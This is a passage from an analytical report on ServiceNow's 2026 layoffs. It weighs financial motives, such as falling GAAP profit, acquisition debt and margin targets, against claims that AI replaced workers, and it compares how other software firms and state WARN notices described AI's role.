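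Most employees had little reason to make that comparison. In April, McDermott had presented not replacing leavers as the way to keep the total level, according to Digital Today (2026), which traced the remarks to a CNBC report. Hoodline reported that many staff likewise took his words on the earnings call to mean that resignations and AI would shrink the workforce without formal layoffs. They also could not tell how much attrition the plan required, because McDermott's figure of 3,500 acquired staff did not appear until December.

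ServiceNow had decided in April to eliminate a dedicated quality-engineering department, according to the staffing firm KORE1, whose account Hoodline repeated. If that is right, the company was already cutting jobs the same month McDermott spoke of a steady headcount.

In July a ServiceNow spokesperson described the target as something "we shared earlier this year", but the company had originally said it would reach the target through attrition. In an unverified post that The Daily Dot collected in October, a commenter said the remaining staff were doing the minimum while "waiting to see if their number is up".

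## The financial explanation: growing sales, falling profit and investor pressure

ServiceNow's sales were strong, but on 22 July the company reported that its quarterly net profit under standard US accounting rules had fallen by 23 per cent. The common description of the July layoffs as coming despite strong earnings is therefore inaccurate. According to the financial explanation, ServiceNow had spent billions on acquisitions and promised investors higher margins, and it cut jobs to help keep that promise.

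### Strong sales, lower profit

For April to June, ServiceNow (2026) reported subscription revenue of $3.877 billion, 24.5 per cent more than a year earlier. It raised its full-year forecast to about $15.77 billion, from the roughly $15.55 billion Fortune (2026) reported in January. Its AI products passed $1 billion in annual contract value (ACV), the yearly value of customers' contracts. That is about 6 per cent of the subscription revenue it expected for 2026.

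Part of the growth came from early revenue and acquisitions. Strong demand from the US federal government moved some revenue from the third quarter into the second. According to *Wall Street is finally starting to buy ServiceNow CEO Bill McDermott's story* (Kahn, 2026), some analysts thought a price change on 1 July had also led customers to renew early. The total also includes sales by Moveworks, Veza and Armis, which ServiceNow did not own a year earlier. Even so, the company expected subscriptions to grow by 20.5 per cent in the next quarter, which is fast for a business of its size.

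Whether profit rose or fell depends on the measure. GAAP profit follows standard US accounting rules. Non-GAAP profit leaves out several costs that ServiceNow describes as non-cash or non-recurring, including share-based pay and severance. The table starts with GAAP operating profit (revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and investment gains) and adds those costs back.

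| April to June, $ million | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **GAAP operating profit** | **358** | **162** |
| Share-based pay | 499 | 655 |
| Amortisation of acquired assets | 25 | 219 |
| Costs of carrying out acquisitions | 14 | 75 |
| Severance | 29 | 62 |
| Write-down of assets | 30 | 0 |
| **Non-GAAP operating profit** | **955** | **1,173** |

The non-GAAP operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) was 29.5 per cent in both years. The GAAP margin fell from 11 per cent to 4 per cent.

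Net profit, which also counts interest, tax and investments, fell from $385 million to $298 million. It would have fallen much further without a $273 million rise in the value of ServiceNow's stakes in other companies. These gains were unrealised, meaning that ServiceNow had not sold the stakes for cash. Without investment gains, profit before tax would have dropped from $466 million to $165 million.

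GAAP operating profit rose from $451 million to $503 million in the first quarter but fell in the second, when the accounts first included Armis.

### Where the extra costs came from

Revenue rose by $772 million over the year, while operating costs rose by $968 million. The largest increase was in the cost of providing subscriptions, which went from $625 million to $1,030 million. Of that $405 million rise, $154 million was amortisation and $20 million was share-based pay. The other $231 million came almost entirely from running the software.

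When ServiceNow buys a company such as Armis, it records the company's technology and customer relationships as assets, then charges part of their cost against profit each year. Layoffs cannot reduce this charge, called amortisation, because it depends on what ServiceNow has already paid for acquisitions. Across the whole company, amortisation rose by $194 million, almost exactly the amount by which GAAP operating profit fell.

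ServiceNow pays the cost of running its software in cash, and that cost grows with use. The cost of subscriptions, excluding amortisation, share-based pay and severance, rose by 44 per cent, nearly twice as fast as subscription revenue. The company linked its forecast for this year's gross margin to more customers running its software in the large cloud providers' data centres and to customers adopting AI faster. It did not separate the two effects, so the share that comes from AI is unknown.

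ServiceNow kept its non-GAAP margin at 29.5 per cent by holding down spending elsewhere. On the same non-GAAP basis, the combined cost of sales and marketing, research and administration rose by only 17 per cent, from $1,649 million to $1,934 million. Much of that spending is on pay, so slower hiring probably helped to limit the increase. The June layoffs did not, because the Californian staff who received notice were still on the payroll.

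This suggests that AI could lead to job losses without taking over people's work. If AI products are expensive to run, a company that wants to keep its margin has to save on something else, and staff are a large expense. Selling AI products can also require more labour. ServiceNow's professional services business, which helps customers install its software, went from a gross profit of $3 million to a loss of $29 million. *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target* (Moadel, 2026) reported that Mastantuono said in October that large AI deals needed extra help with deployment.

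AI products also bring in money. Before the October results, Richmond (2026) reported in *Live* that customers who upgraded to the AI versions of ServiceNow's products paid 20 to 30 per cent more. According to 金融界, the company began the year aiming for $1 billion of AI contracts, then raised the target to $1.5 billion in May and $1.7 billion in October. The effect on profit depends on whether those prices rise faster than computing costs.

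### The debt

ServiceNow owed $1.5 billion at the end of 2025 and $7.5 billion six months later. It spent $7.45 billion on acquisitions in the second quarter, nearly all of it on Armis. It raised $3.9 billion by selling bonds and had $2.1 billion in short-term debt at the end of June. Its holdings of cash and marketable securities fell from $10.1 billion to $6.7 billion over the half-year.

The purchases also reduced profit in two other ways. ServiceNow earned less interest on its smaller savings, $70 million in the quarter compared with $116 million a year earlier, and it paid interest on the new debt. The results do not list the interest paid separately, but the line that includes it rose from a net cost of $8 million to $67 million, excluding investment gains. If interest accounts for most of that increase, paying for acquisitions was costing the company roughly $100 million a quarter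 in lost and added interest.

Neither effect changes the operating margin, but both reduce earnings per share, which Wall Street analysts forecast each quarter. In October ServiceNow reported non-GAAP earnings of $1.00 a share, two cents below the forecast. *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌*, published by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, attributed the shortfall mainly to lower interest income and the cost of debt after the Armis purchase.

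### How layoffs raise the non-GAAP margin

Non-GAAP profit excludes severance, the money a company pays employees when it dismisses them, but includes the savings in wages. A layoff therefore improves this figure as soon as the employee leaves.

Suppose an employee receives $150,000 a year in salary and benefits and $50,000 in shares. The company dismisses them halfway through the year with $75,000 in severance.

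| Effect on that year's profit | GAAP | Non-GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year's salary and benefits saved | +$75,000 | +$75,000 |
| Half a year's share-based pay saved | +$25,000 | Not counted |
| Severance | −$75,000 | Not counted |
| **Total** | **+$25,000** | **+$75,000** |

The company reports three times as much improvement under the non-GAAP measure as under GAAP. From the following year, both measures include the full salary saving if the company does not replace the employee.

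ServiceNow recorded $62 million in severance in the second quarter, which would include the June round but not the July one. It recorded $18 million in the first quarter, before either round, and $29 million in the spring of 2025. McDermott said in January 2026 that ServiceNow had made no layoffs, so the company was evidently paying some people to leave without calling their departures layoffs.

In the same results, ServiceNow forecast that severance would cost about 1 per cent of third-quarter revenue, or roughly $40 million. It made that forecast six days before the July notices, which strongly suggests that it had already budgeted for the second round. It also forecast a non-GAAP operating margin of 31 per cent, up from 29.5 per cent.

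The actual non-GAAP margin was 32.5 per cent, according to 金融界. 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) reported a GAAP margin of 9.5 per cent, down from 17 per cent a year earlier. The 23-point gap between the two margins matches ServiceNow's forecast, which implies that the total excluded costs were close to plan. Severance was therefore probably near $40 million, unless it differed from plan and another excluded cost offset the difference.

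On that estimate, severance came to about $100 million over the two quarters. If individual departures usually cost $20 million a quarter, the layoffs themselves cost about $60 million. That is between $67,000 and $133,000 for each of the 450 to 900 people who probably lost their jobs. Packages of that size are plausible for a software company, so nothing in the accounts indicates that the layoffs were much larger than the company implied.

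The savings were modest for a company of this size. McDermott's December remarks imply a cost of $167,000 a year per employee, so cutting 450 to 900 jobs saves $75 million to $150 million a year. That is $19 million to $38 million a quarter, or roughly half a point to one point of margin. The acquisitions probably cost the company more than twice as much in lost interest income and interest payments.

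The layoffs also explain little of the better margin in the third quarter, which beat ServiceNow's forecast by 1.5 percentage points, or about $62 million. Even if 900 people had left on the first day of the quarter, the savings would have accounted for only three-fifths of that amount. But the Californians who received notice in July stayed on the payroll until two days before the quarter ended.

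### Share-based pay and the promises for 2029 and 2030

Like most large technology companies, ServiceNow pays employees partly in its own shares. This costs no cash, but each new share reduces the portion of the company that existing shareholders own. A company can offset this by spending cash to buy back shares.

At its investor day on 4 May, ServiceNow promised to reduce share-based pay to less than 10 per cent of revenue by 2029. In its next results, share-based pay was about 16.5 per cent of revenue, a percentage point higher than a year earlier. It had risen by 31 per cent to $655 million, faster than revenue. Share-based pay for research and development staff rose by 44 per cent. Shares granted to engineers from the acquired companies may explain part of that increase.

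The promise affects headcount. ServiceNow is aiming for at least $30 billion in subscription revenue by 2030, which requires growth of about 17 per cent a year. At that rate, its revenue would be roughly $26 billion in 2029. Ten per cent of that is $2.6 billion, the same as ServiceNow's current annual share-based pay. To keep the promise, it has to hold share-based pay at roughly today's level for three years while sales grow by more than half.

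A company that hired in proportion to its sales could keep this promise only by giving each employee far fewer shares, or by replacing shares with cash, which would lower its non-GAAP margin. A company with a flat headcount can keep the average award about the same. The promise therefore gives ServiceNow a financial reason to limit its staff that is unrelated to what AI can do. The layoffs themselves make only a small difference, because share-based pay averages about $87,000 a year per employee and 900 departures would reduce the total by about 3 per cent.

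At the same event, ServiceNow set a broader target for its subscription growth and free cash flow margin, which it wants to add up to more than 60 by 2030. The margin is the share of revenue left as cash after running costs and equipment. In July, the company forecast 21 per cent growth and a 35 per cent margin for 2026, a total of 56. Software investors often make a similar calculation using revenue growth and profit margin and, as Kahn explains, they traditionally looked for a total of 40.

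If growth slows to 17 per cent, the margin must reach at least 43 per cent for the two to total 60. ServiceNow can achieve that only if costs grow more slowly than sales for several years. AI might make that possible by saving labour, but the target would create the same pressure to cut costs even if AI worked less well than McDermott says.

### The fear that AI will replace business software

Well before the layoffs, investors feared that companies would use AI agents to build their own tools and stop paying for software such as ServiceNow's. The nickname for this scenario is the "SaaSpocalypse", from SaaS, or software as a service, which means software that customers rent by subscription.

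By January, ServiceNow's shares had lost 40 per cent of their value in a year, according to Fortune. That month the company forecast higher sales than analysts expected, but this did little to reassure investors, according to Bloomberg's *ServiceNow Strong Results Overshadowed by AI Disruption Fear* (2026). By the morning of 22 July, the shares had fallen by another third since the start of the year.

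That day the shares fell a further 6.5 per cent, after a report that OpenAI was planning a product called Presence. According to Kahn, the product would build AI agents into the internal operations of large organisations, the market ServiceNow wants for itself. McDermott replies that companies still need ServiceNow's workflows to act on what a model suggests, and he presents ServiceNow as a way for AI developers to reach large companies. In October ServiceNow announced a wider partnership with OpenAI.

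ServiceNow published its results after the market closed on 22 July, and its shares rose by as much as 7 per cent in evening trading. The new information that evening was the sales figures and the higher forecast. The June layoffs had been public for almost six weeks, and investors cannot have been rewarding the July layoffs, because ServiceNow did not file notice of them until 28 July.

The gain did not last, as the shares fell 8.7 per cent the next day, according to edgar.tools' *ServiceNow raises full-year 2026 subscription revenue outlook after Q2 beat*.

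A much larger rise followed, this time after the layoffs. The shares closed at $150.13 on 28 October, at least 60 per cent above their level on 23 July, based on the prices in *ServiceNow Has Lost About $59 Billion in Value in 14 Trading Days* (Phillips, 2026). The rise added about $59 billion to the company's value, nearly 400 times the most that the layoffs could save in a year. The layoffs may have helped a little, but they are far too small to explain a rise of that size.

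Events in late October suggest that investors cared more about future sales than about savings. ServiceNow reported a better third-quarter margin than it had forecast, but it also predicted that growth in contracted revenue due over the next 12 months would slow from 20.5 per cent to 18.5 per cent. The shares fell 26.9 per cent the next day, their largest one-day fall since the company went public in 2012. Mastantuono said that some customers had renewed early, which moved contracts out of the fourth quarter, and that the measure was an imperfect guide to the next year's revenue. By 17 November the share price had fallen to $92.86.

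The reaction was so large partly because the shares were expensive. Before the results, they cost about 99 times the company's yearly earnings per share, by Richmond's figures, compared with nearly 60 times in July. Investors who pay that much are counting on years of growth, which layoffs do little to provide.

### Whether ServiceNow needed the savings

The main objection to the financial explanation is that ServiceNow could easily have afforded to keep everyone. It expected free cash flow of about $5.7 billion in 2026, roughly 38 times the layoffs' maximum annual savings. It had spent $2.2 billion on share buybacks in the first quarter, enough to employ 900 people for more than 14 years. The fall in GAAP profit came largely from amortisation and share-based pay, neither of which uses cash.

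ServiceNow's cash flow was somewhat weaker than its headline figures suggest. The company reported that free cash flow rose from $535 million to $634 million in the second quarter, but its definition adds back payments connected with acquisitions. Without that adjustment, free cash flow fell from $526 million to $473 million. This was still a comfortable surplus, and suspending share buybacks in the second and third quarters left more cash for other uses. The company was therefore not forced to lay anyone off by weak sales or a shortage of cash.

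A profitable company may still cut jobs to meet an earnings target. Once everyone laid off had left, the cuts would add between one and three cents after tax to ServiceNow's quarterly non-GAAP earnings per share. The company missed the October forecast by two cents, so managers who expected a close result would have had a reason to look for savings of this size.

The evidence for that motive is circumstantial. ServiceNow promised higher margins in May, filed its first layoff notices five weeks later, and included both more severance and a higher margin in the same forecast. No executive has publicly said that the company cut jobs to reach a profit target. The accounts also don't show why the savings had to come from these employees, when cutting contractors, office space or marketing would have raised the margin too.

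## Did AI take over the work of the people who were cut?

For most of the jobs ServiceNow cut, there is no public evidence that AI took over the work. The company has described in detail how AI answers routine requests for technical help, but reports of the layoffs mention salespeople, consultants, marketers, trainers, engineers and managers. If AI agents had replaced people directly, the cuts should have fallen mainly in the departments where the agents work. A company that needed room for acquired staff, or wanted higher margins, could have made cuts in any department.

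### Which jobs ServiceNow cut

The California filings list job titles, so they are the best record of who lost their jobs. Directors, senior managers, staff engineers and senior consultants held roughly half of the 63 jobs cut in San Diego, according to Hoodline's summary of the San Diego Union-Tribune's report on the June notice. Staff engineer is a high rank at software companies, usually for people who design systems and review other engineers' work. The cuts there centred on consulting, senior engineering and sales to medium-sized companies.

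According to HRKatha's *ServiceNow cuts hundreds of jobs as company cites AI efficiencies* (2026), current and former employees gave a broader list of teams affected by the June round: solution consulting, sales, product marketing, and learning and development. Solution consultants are technical specialists who help salespeople show potential customers how the software would work in their business. Learning and development staff train other employees.

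Reports of the July round are vaguer, although it accounted for 287 of the 404 jobs in the California notices. Narayan wrote that it mainly hit technology and product teams, but gave no job titles or numbers. If Narayan is right, the cuts shifted from people who sell the software towards those who design and build it.

The seniority of the San Diego staff matters because senior engineers cost more. *ServiceNow Layoffs 2026* (Carter, 2026) cites figures from the pay website Levels.fyi that put ServiceNow engineers at $152,000 a year in the lowest grade and well over $600,000 in the sixth. Dismissing an engineer from either grade makes room for one acquired employee, but dismissing the senior one saves about four times as much. The June list therefore fits the financial explanation somewhat better than the headcount one. The layoffs may also have saved more than an average cost of $167,000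 per employee would suggest. But 63 people in one office are a small sample, and that office may already have had an unusually senior staff.

### Where AI was already doing the work

ServiceNow's best-documented automation is in first-level IT support, which deals with simple and frequent problems. ServiceNow says this level has needed no human handling since September 2025, nine months before the first layoff notices.

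The help desk was probably small. In its account of the project, ServiceNow reports one human support worker for about every 1,000 employees. Its workforce is more than 33,000 including contractors, which implies about 33 support workers. If 85 per cent of them moved to other jobs, as the company says, it redeployed about 28 people, equal to 3 to 6 per cent of the 450 to 900 jobs it probably cut worldwide. The ratio might instead describe the desk after automation, when only 15 per cent of the staff remained. In that case, the original desk had about 220 people and about 190 of them moved, which is still well below the estimated number laid off.

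Customer support is the other department where AI handles most cases. Fisher (2025), in *ServiceNow Hasn’t Cut Its Customer Service Headcount, Despite Deflecting 75% of Cases*, reported in September 2025 that the number of support staff had stayed flat while AI dealt with about three-quarters of customers' cases. By January 2026 the company put that share at 90 per cent. If it measured both in the same way, the share of cases that reached a person fell by about 60 per cent in a few months, from about 25 in every 100 to ten. That would be a strong reason to expect cuts in customer support, but none of the reports on the layoffs names that department.

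At ServiceNow's competitor Salesforce, by contrast, the job losses came in the department where the company's own AI agents worked. Fisher reports that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had cut its customer service team from 9,000 to 5,000 people after introducing the agents. Other factors may also have contributed to that decision.

A smaller productivity gain may explain why ServiceNow did not do the same. In McKinsey's *Using AI to unlock growth*, the ServiceNow executive Paul Fipps put the gain across customer, HR and IT support at more than 20 per cent. With a gain of 20 per cent, five people could do the work that previously took six. But ServiceNow's subscription revenue grows by more than 20 per cent a year. If support work grows as fast, the company would need as many people after a year as it did before the gain.

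The table compares the reported cuts with what ServiceNow and its suppliers have said AI does in each kind of work.

| Work | Named in reports of the cuts? | Reported use or effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| IT support | No | Resolves 90% of requests |
| Customer support | No | Handled 75% of cases in 2025, later 90% |
| Sales | June | Prepares sellers for meetings, completes price quotes |
| Consulting | June | Could save implementation consultants 15 hours a week by 2030 |
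| Product marketing, staff training | June | No comparable figure |
| Software engineering | June and July | Improved engineers' performance by 5–8% in 2024; writes and reviews code |

The mismatch counts against the simplest AI explanation, that an agent learned a task and the company dismissed the person who used to do it. AI could still have contributed to the cuts less directly.

One possibility is that managers whose teams use agents can supervise more people, which would lead to the hourglass structure that the personnel chief, Jacqui Canney, described in May. ServiceNow could then dismiss a director without any software doing the director's job. This would fit the San Diego list, but no one has reported how many people ServiceNow's managers supervised before and after the layoffs.

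The fixed headcount also means that hiring in one department can require a cut in an unrelated one. A help-desk technician who moves to the security team still counts towards the total, so to hire an AI engineer the company has to leave another job empty or cut one. According to Walker, some of the technicians went to the centres where ServiceNow receives visiting executives. They may now do work similar to that of the sales staff who left. But only about 28 people moved, so these moves could explain few of the layoffs.

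### The end of the quality-engineering department

The reported case closest to replacement happened before either round of layoffs. According to Carter, ServiceNow abolished its separate quality-engineering department, which had several hundred engineers, in an internal memo on 14 April. It let the engineers choose between becoming software developers and leaving with severance, but did not offer the developer jobs to most of their managers and senior leads.

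Quality engineers look for faults in software before customers receive it. Much of their work at ServiceNow was writing automated tests, small programs that use the product as a customer would. A test might open a form, order a laptop and check that the request reaches the right manager. The engineers ran these tests when the product changed, to see whether a new feature had broken an old one.

AI is well suited to writing software tests because they follow regular patterns and a developer can run one immediately to see whether it works. Anthropic, which supplies ServiceNow with AI models, says ServiceNow's technical teams use its coding assistant to review code, find faults and automate repetitive development tasks. Carter argues that quality engineering closely matches a type of AI tool that ServiceNow already used internally, but does not name the tool or show that it took over the department's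 tests.

The offer of developer jobs suggests that ServiceNow may instead have wanted developers to test their own code, with the former quality engineers joining them. Software companies can organise the work that way without AI, though a coding assistant makes it easier by drafting the tests. If that was the plan, AI would have helped to abolish a department while many of its people stayed at the company.

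No better source than Carter has emerged for these claims. Carter, a recruiter at KORE1, discloses that the firm earns a fee when a company hires through it. The account of the memo relies on anonymous posts on Blind and TheLayoff, two sites where employees discuss their companies. Hoodline's version comes from KORE1, so it is not independent confirmation. Carter has some direct knowledge, because KORE1 had found new jobs for three of the engineers within about six weeks. That supports the claim that some engineers left, but it is little evidence of how many did or why.

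Public records allow a partial check. Carter says many of the quality engineers were in San Diego and Santa Clara, but ServiceNow filed no layoff notice in California until 10 June. The company may have stayed below the state's threshold of 50 layoffs at a site within 30 days, treated those who took severance as having chosen to leave, or kept some of the engineers on until the June notices.

ServiceNow's accounts also suggest that few people left. The company recorded $44 million more severance in the second quarter than in the first, and that had to cover both the April decision and the June layoffs. At $100,000 a person, it would cover about 440 people. HRKatha reported that the June round alone eliminated a three-figure number of jobs, so the money is unlikely to have also covered several hundred departures in April. Most of the engineers probably became developers, unless the department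 was smaller than Carter says or the severance packages were modest.

If Carter's account is broadly right, this case is the hardest to reconcile with McDermott's statement in December that ServiceNow laid off nobody because of AI. The company could reply that the engineers had a choice, but that would not apply to the managers and senior leads who were not offered developer jobs.

### What AI does for programmers

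How many engineers AI makes unnecessary depends partly on how a company measures their output. AI can speed up writing code without speeding up the later stages of the work. Colleagues usually review a change before the company accepts it, and the company then has to test and release the finished product.

Suppose an AI tool lets programmers write twice as much code, but the company releases only 25 per cent more software because reviews take as long as before. The company might conclude from the amount of code that it could produce as much as before with half as many programmers, but the same reasoning based on releases would give a cut of only 20 per cent. Both calculations assume that output is proportional to staff, which is doubtful when work piles up at one stage, such as review.

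If AI produces more code for people to check, the experienced engineers who check it, such as the staff engineers in San Diego, become more useful. A company could still decide that it had too many of them, or that it wanted engineers who know AI systems better, but faster coding alone is a weak reason to dismiss reviewers. It is a better reason to hire fewer people to write routine code, and the reports do not give the number of such people among the July cuts.

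ServiceNow's published figures for engineers are old. Fortune (2024) reported that their performance had improved by 5 to 8 per cent. At the time, generative AI was doing the work of 50 full-time employees across the company, or roughly 0.2 per cent of the workforce. Coding tools have improved a lot since then, so these figures are a poor guide to 2026.

### What AI does for sellers and consultants

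The evidence on sales comes mostly from companies with AI products to sell. Anthropic says a tool built on its Claude models gathers information about potential customers for ServiceNow's salespeople, and that it cut their preparation time by up to 95 per cent in early tests. Preparation is only part of the job. If a salesperson spends four hours of a 40-hour week on it, the tool would free up to 3.8 hours, just under a tenth of the week, and ten salespeople could do roughly the work of eleven.

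In May ServiceNow also announced AI specialists for managing customers, which Fortune reported could close a sales quote without human help. Preparing a quote, which lists what the customer would receive and at what price, can take a lot of clerical work when the software is complicated. Selling to medium-sized companies would be a sensible place to use such a tool, because each contract is smaller and justifies less of a salesperson's time. The San Diego cuts included jobs selling to such companies. But the announcement came only five weeks before the June notices, and nothing published shows how many of ServiceNow's own quotes the software was completing.

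In April 2025, ServiceNow made a more dramatic claim, crediting its AI agents with a 16-fold improvement in turning leads (people or companies that might buy) into sales. The investor Tunguz (2025) called the figure staggering and worked through an example in which the success rate rose from 5 to 80 per cent. The starting rate cannot have been above 6.25 per cent, because 16 times that is 100 per cent. If the gain had applied to all of ServiceNow's leads, sales should have risen far faster than the 20-odd per cent a year the company reports. The figure more likely describes a narrow group of leads that few salespeople had time to pursue, in which case AI was doing work that people had not been doing.

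ServiceNow has given a forecast about consultants for 2030 but has said little about the present. The forecast covers people who set up software after a sale, whereas HRKatha's list names consultants who help win the sale. Independent research on either group would be more useful than the company's claims.

### The evidence that would settle it

Job adverts are the easiest evidence to check. If ServiceNow dismissed a solution consultant and then advertised a similar post, AI had not removed the need for that work. After the June layoffs, LatestLY found openings on the company's careers site for applied AI, engineering and solution architecture. Solution architects design systems for customers, which overlaps with what solution consultants do, and engineering jobs were also among those cut. This overlap fits the company's argument about skills better than it fits replacement by AI, but the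 categories are broad. A proper test would match individual adverts to the job titles in the California notices, including the July ones.

An AI agent might now do a dismissed employee's tasks, colleagues might share them, or the company might have stopped doing them. Hoodline reported a concern that losing senior staff could slow customers' projects. Such delays would suggest that software had not replaced those staff. In October an anonymous commenter quoted by The Daily Dot said that the employees who would do anything for customers had gone, and another complained that ServiceNow was neglecting its core product in favour of AI. These comments are unverified and cannot establish what happened to the work, but neither describes an AI agent doing it.

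Output per employee in each department would be more informative. Company-wide revenue per employee will rise by about a fifth in 2026 if headcount is flat, but part of that rise comes from higher prices and acquired businesses. In sales, one could compare the number of contracts signed per salesperson before and after the company introduced an AI tool. If the company cut a third of its salespeople while contracts per salesperson rose by a tenth, AI could account for only part of the reduction.

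ServiceNow probably has much of this information. Its executives told Walker that a company has to track the time AI frees up "because otherwise you lose it". Its AI Control Tower software records how many agents are running and what value they produce. The company has published results for the help desk and HR, where it says it avoided layoffs. By early December it had not published similar figures for the departments named in reports of the cuts.

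California will soon require employers to disclose more when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The governor signed the law on 30 September 2026, two days after ServiceNow's July layoffs took effect, and the company had already filed all four of its notices.

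## Can a company's stated reason for layoffs be trusted?

A company's statement that AI did or did not cause its layoffs is weak evidence on its own, because companies have reasons both to exaggerate AI's role and to hide it. Both motives apply strongly to ServiceNow, which sells AI to large employers. Official records seldom settle the question, since they either don't cover AI or rely on the employer's own answer.

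### Why companies credit AI or deny it

When ServiceNow said in June that its platform was making the company more efficient, it was also advertising the platform. A customer deciding whether to pay for AI agents would like to see that the seller needs fewer people because it uses them.

Investors give companies a second reason to credit AI. A company that blames layoffs on overhiring admits a mistake, but if it credits AI, it can present them as progress. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics wrote in January 2026 that it suspected some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story", according to Allwork.Space (2026). Business-software companies may feel this pressure more than most, because their investors already feared that AI would replace their products.

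But blaming AI for layoffs can anger the employees who remain. If they believe that software took their colleagues' jobs, they have less reason to help automate their own. The managers who buy ServiceNow's help-desk software might also worry about jobs on their own teams, since they often run help desks. Sarah Rodehorst, who heads a company that makes software for managing layoffs, told Bloomberg there was "real reputational risk" in explicitly blaming AI, according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).

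David Shargel, a lawyer at Bracewell (2026), warned that companies could face serious consequences if financial regulators thought they had misled investors about the reason for layoffs. He added that employees may recognise a false explanation, because they tend to know how much AI their employer uses.

By December, McDermott was saying that AI had let ServiceNow leave 6,000 jobs unfilled but had not caused any layoffs. This position suits both sets of incentives, because the company can tell investors and customers that its software saves labour without telling dismissed employees that AI was the cause. The position could still be true, since a company whose AI had reduced hiring without causing layoffs would say the same thing.

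### The argument over AI washing

Critics use the term "AI washing" when a company falsely blames AI for layoffs. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Forrester applies the term to two practices. In one, a company points vaguely to AI to justify cuts it is making for other reasons. In the other, it lays people off too early because it expects AI to make it more efficient. Only the first is necessarily dishonest, since a company doing the second may simply have forecast badly.

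The critics' best evidence is a survey of hiring managers by the careers site Resume.org. According to People Managing People, 17 per cent said their companies explicitly blamed AI for layoffs when the real reason was financial, and another 42 per cent said their companies "somewhat" did so. Hiring managers may not know why their directors ordered a cut, but their admissions are still stronger evidence than outsiders' suspicions.

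In a second survey, of more than 1,000 executives, 60 per cent said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI efficiencies, and only 2 per cent said they had made large cuts because of AI they were already using, according to Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?*. If those answers are typical, most companies that cite AI as the reason for layoffs are referring to efficiencies they expect but don't yet have.

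The best reply is that a plan to use AI can itself cause layoffs. Suppose an executive dismisses 100 people only because he believes AI agents will do their work by the spring. AI caused those layoffs even if the agents turn out to be useless. The 2 per cent also leaves out smaller cuts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but that there was also "some real displacement", Fortune reported. Altman sells AI too, so he has an interest in people believing that it can do their work.

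The reply defends a company that says it is preparing for AI, but not one that claims results it hasn't achieved. ServiceNow said in June that it had already achieved efficiencies, yet its published results come from the help desk and HR rather than the teams named in reports of the cuts.

### How other software companies explained their cuts

On 22 July, the day ServiceNow reported its results, the Israeli software company Monday.com announced that it would lay off about 620 people, a fifth of its staff. *'Painful Decision'* (Kovar, 2026) quotes its co-chief executive Eran Zinman as writing that "this decision was not made to reduce costs or replace people with AI". Monday.com built its software to help customers manage their work, and it now wants AI agents to do some of that work for them. Zinman said this required fewer layers of management and closer contact with customers. By his account,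 AI changed what the company sells and therefore the staff it wanted.

Outsiders will be able to check part of that denial. Zinman said that improving margins was not the purpose and that Monday.com would reinvest the vast majority of the savings in staff, products, AI and growth. His claim will be hard to believe if the company's profit margin rises sharply over the next year. Monday.com also expected to write down the value of some of its offices by $30 million to $35 million, about as much as it expected to spend on severance and related costs. The write-down suggests that it does not expect to refill those offices soon.

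Salesforce told officials in Washington state and California that it would cut 133 jobs from 5 October, its third round of the year. The Washington notice ruled out relocation and outsourcing as causes but did not mention AI (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce is cutting 133 more jobs. The filings don't mention AI*). Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, had spent the previous year crediting AI tools with making the company more efficient. The Washington jobs were mostly in engineering and included a senior vice-president, so they were not the routine support work Benioff had earlier said AI agents were taking over.

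Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, cut about 17 per cent of its staff. It said it wanted to simplify the company and speed up its AI plans.

| Company | Size of the cut | Stated reason | Financial position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday.com | About 620 people, 20% | New strategy built on AI; denied replacing people with AI | Expected net charges of $45–55 million; planned to reinvest most of the savings |
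| Intuit | About 17% | Simpler organisation, faster AI plans | Profitable and growing |
| Salesforce | 133 people, 0.2% (third round of 2026) | None in the Washington notice; chief executive credits AI with efficiency | Sales growth rising again after six quarters below 10% |
| ServiceNow | Probably 450–900 people, 1.5–3% | Efficiency, new structure and AI skills; later denied that AI caused layoffs | Subscription sales up 24.5%, GAAP net profit down 23% |

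ServiceNow most resembles Salesforce. Both cut a small share of their staff while their chief executives praised what AI had done for the company, and neither company's notices established a cause. But McDermott's denial in December is closer to Zinman's.

Larger layoffs need more explanation. A company that dismisses a fifth of its staff has decided to become a different kind of organisation, and Monday.com and Intuit both described such a plan. A company of 29,000 people could dismiss 2 per cent of them through an ordinary budget review. ServiceNow's layoffs can therefore be explained without a large change in what AI can do, although a modest gain in productivity could also produce a cut of that size.

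None of the four companies said that AI had taken over the work of the people laid off in these rounds. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four sell AI products and face similar incentives.

### What official notices ask about AI

ServiceNow sent its four notices to California, which did not ask employers for a reason. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that the state will start asking about AI in July 2027, when a law its governor signed in September takes effect. The state's employment department will also have to publish a quarterly summary of job losses caused by technology. Labour unions sponsored the law, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and potential penalties.

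The new law would probably not have changed what ServiceNow filed. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), it applies when AI or other automation "wholly or substantially" causes the job losses by replacing or automating jobs. A company that dismisses a consultant to make room for an AI engineer has not automated the consultant's job. ServiceNow says that AI caused none of its layoffs, so by its own account it would have had nothing to disclose. The law also leaves the size thresholds unchanged, according to Littler, so layoffs below them will still require no notice.

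Since March 2025, New York's layoff notice form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks it must name the technology. In a little over a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none cited AI or automation, according to National Law Review.

That result is surprising given what employers say in public. Across the United States, employers blamed AI for nearly 5 per cent of the job cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2025. At that rate, seven or eight of those 160 companies would have ticked the box. The comparison is rough, because the 5 per cent is a share of job cuts, not of companies, and a few large employers may account for most of it.

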